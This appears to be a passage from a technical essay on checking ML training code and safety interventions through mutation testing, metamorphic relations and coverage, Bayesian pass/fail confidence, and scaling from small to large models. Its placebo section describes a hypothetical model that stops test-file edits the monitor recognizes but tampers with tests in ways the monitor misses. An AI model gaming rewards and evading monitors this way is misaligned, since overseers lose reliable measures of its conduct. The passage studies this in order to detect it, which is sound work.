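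In later work on a much larger scale, Jahan and colleagues put 4,096 faults into transformers, the type of network behind language models, and did nearly 55,000 fine-tuning runs. They could detect an effect on the final score for 81.7% of the faults in encoders, which they tested on classification, but only 55.1% in decoders, which predict the next token. Almost half of the decoder faults therefore had no detectable effect on the usual measure of performance across five pairs of runs. The researchers dropped these faults before training their diagnostic tool, so the tool's good detection scores don't show whether it can detect them.

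They also describe a real fault in Hugging Face's Diffusers library. To speed up the model, the library merged several layers into one, but the small add-on weights used for fine-tuning stayed attached to the old layers, which the model no longer used. Training finished without an error, and the only sign was that fine-tuning didn't change the model's behavior. Testing the basic relation that switching something on must change the output would have caught the fault.

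Gwardys's results by type of fault also suggest that checking specific relations works better than checking general signs of health. His library caught 96% of the faults that cut the gradient, 93% of those that ignored the attention mask and 89% of those that trained a supposedly frozen layer. The commonly recommended check of whether a model can learn a single batch caught none of them. These rates apply only to faults in the model itself, which are a minority of real bugs, as the small number within the library's reach showed.

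Existing checks in research code may catch very little. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, changed random seeds, library versions, data splits and the number of cross-validation folds in published research code. The projects' own checks detected 2 of 23 changes, or 8.7%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Many of the checks only confirmed that the program finished. Some of the misses were not faults, since a good test of a scientific claim should still pass when the seed changes by one.

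### Who should plant the faults

Developers who plant their own faults tend to plant the ones their relations were written to catch, so it is better to have the faults planted by a colleague or an AI agent who hasn't seen the tests. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had agents explore 222 machine-learning projects and insert bugs wherever they seemed plausible, without a fixed list of types. This produced more than 6,600 faulty versions. Other agents then tried to repair some of these, and the best model's success rate fell from 95% at the easiest level to 9% at the hardest.

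This measures repair, not how well a test suite detects faults, but a developer could use the same method to supply mutants. The researchers checked which inserted bugs lowered the program's performance. A faulty safety intervention may not affect performance, so the agent would instead need to try to break the safety claim while keeping the task score steady.

A high mutation score still doesn't guarantee that a suite will catch real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it is unclear how closely planted faults resemble real ones. Planting tools generally insert one fault at a time, while real programs often have several, spread across the data preparation, the architecture and the training settings.

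### Metamorphic coverage

Running a suite on thousands of mutants can take days. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) proposes a faster measure of how much a relation can test. It counts the lines of code that run for only one of the two related inputs.

Their example is a function that computes the distance between two numbers, with one branch for when x is larger and another, which wrongly adds 1, for when it is not. One relation to test is that swapping x and y should not change the answer. The two calls use different branches, so only one result is off by 1 and the test exposes the bug. Another relation is that adding the same constant to both numbers should not change the answer. Here both calls use the same branch, so they are wrong by the same amount and the test passes despite the bug. Ordinary coverage counts every line that runs, so it can't distinguish the two relations.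 Metamorphic coverage counts only the lines that one call runs and the other doesn't, so it counts both branches for the first relation and nothing for the second.

The researchers tested the measure on databases, compilers and logic solvers. The lines it counted overlapped with the later fix for 50 of 64 known bugs. Metamorphic testing had already found all 64, so the result doesn't show how the measure performs on bugs that metamorphic relations miss. When the researchers used the measure to guide how they generated new database tests, they found 41% more bugs than with ordinary code coverage.

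On average it took 359 times less computing time than mutation testing, but most of that average comes from one program that often hung when mutated. For the other four programs, the published times give factors between about 29 and 99. A few random inputs tested little in the same experiments. With 100 pairs of inputs, the relations caught between 0.01% and 4.4% of the planted faults, partly because the inputs reached only 15–25% of the code.

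Metamorphic coverage is better suited to the parts of a training program that have many branches, such as the code that parses transcripts, applies the gate or loads the configuration. The gated penalty itself is one line of arithmetic that runs for every input, so its metamorphic coverage is zero, even though its metamorphic relations catch a flipped sign immediately. Ba and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not encounter such a case in their own tests.

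### Turning detection rates into confidence

A developer who knows a suite's detection rate and false alarm rate can work out how much a result should change their mind. The table uses Bayes' rule and assumes that half of all new interventions have a fault. The rates of 9%, from Shulepov, and 71%, from Dwarakanath and colleagues, are rounded and used only as examples of a weak and a fairly good suite.

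| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 5% | 49% | 64% |
| 71% | 5% | 23% | 93% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 71%, plus chance alarms | 64% | 23% | 58% |

A pass from the weak suite lowers the chance of a fault only from 50% to 49%, so it provides almost no evidence that the fault is absent. The last row shows the fairly good suite with twenty statistical relations and no correction for false alarms. A pass is as informative as before, but it is rare, and a failure provides hardly any evidence of a fault.

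### What a full pass leaves open

Faulty code can satisfy every relation. For example, the code for the gated penalty might accidentally use half the strength. Zero strength would still give the ordinary reward, a closed gate would still remove the penalty, opposite strengths would still cancel, and doubling the harm score would still double the penalty. In the toy model with two responses, where the penalty stops interference only above a strength of 0.375, a setting of 0.5 would then act like 0.25, and the model would learn to interfere every time. Comparing one result with a value worked out by hand would catch this fault. In the original example, the reward should be 0.6, but the faulty code returns 0.8.

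Other relations hold whether or not the claim is true. The five relations for the gated penalty assume only that the harm score is zero or more. If someone replaced the score with the length of the response, all five would still hold, so passing them is no evidence that the score measures harm. Testing that requires a relation about content, for example that removing the edit to the test files from a response must lower its harm score. Planting conceptual faults like the length replacement, as well as coding mistakes, shows which relations test the claim.

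A placebo test can fail to reveal that the measure of safety is wrong. Suppose the model edits the tests in 12% of its responses, in a way that the monitor recognizes. After training with the penalty, it does so in only 2%, but in another 10% it tampers with the tests in a way the monitor misses. Shuffled penalties don't train the model to avoid detection, so the monitor still flags 12% of responses after the placebo run. The intervention appears to beat the placebo by 10 percentage points, although the model cheats as often as before. The developer can look for this problem by writing examples of several kinds of cheating and checking which ones the monitor flags, or by evaluating the model with a second monitor that was not used in training.

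### From small models to large ones

Tests that involve training are practical only on small models, and some effects may appear only in large ones. Relations about formulas carry over to large models because a reward function does the same arithmetic for any model, but the behavior of trained models is less certain to carry over.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence, though not about safety. It trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to write code, using three rules for which tests to keep and three seeds for each. The rules ranked in the same order in every seed, and the same tradeoff appeared at both sizes, with stricter filtering leading to more programs that exceeded their resource limits. Results varied less between seeds in the larger model, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points, compared with 0.7–1.0 in the smaller one. If that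 holds elsewhere, detecting the same difference takes more seeds with a small model than with a large one.

Preventative steering with the sycophancy vector, at the highest coefficient, lowered attack success in the smaller Qwen model but not in the larger one. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance, but a developer who had tested only the smaller model would have expected the larger one to benefit too.

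Testing at several sizes shows whether an effect is growing or shrinking, but it doesn't allow a precise forecast. Suppose a penalty reduces cheating by 10 points in a model with 100 million parameters, 6 points at 1 billion and 2 points at 10 billion. A straight line through these results predicts that the penalty would increase cheating by 2 points at 100 billion. With a standard deviation of 4 points and eight runs per group at each size (48 runs in all), the downward trend is statistically clear. But the 95% interval for the prediction runs from a 4-point reduction to an 8-point increase, even if the trend is a straight line. The developer would know not to rely on the small-model result, and would have to measure cheating in early checkpoints of the live run to learn whether the penalty still helps.
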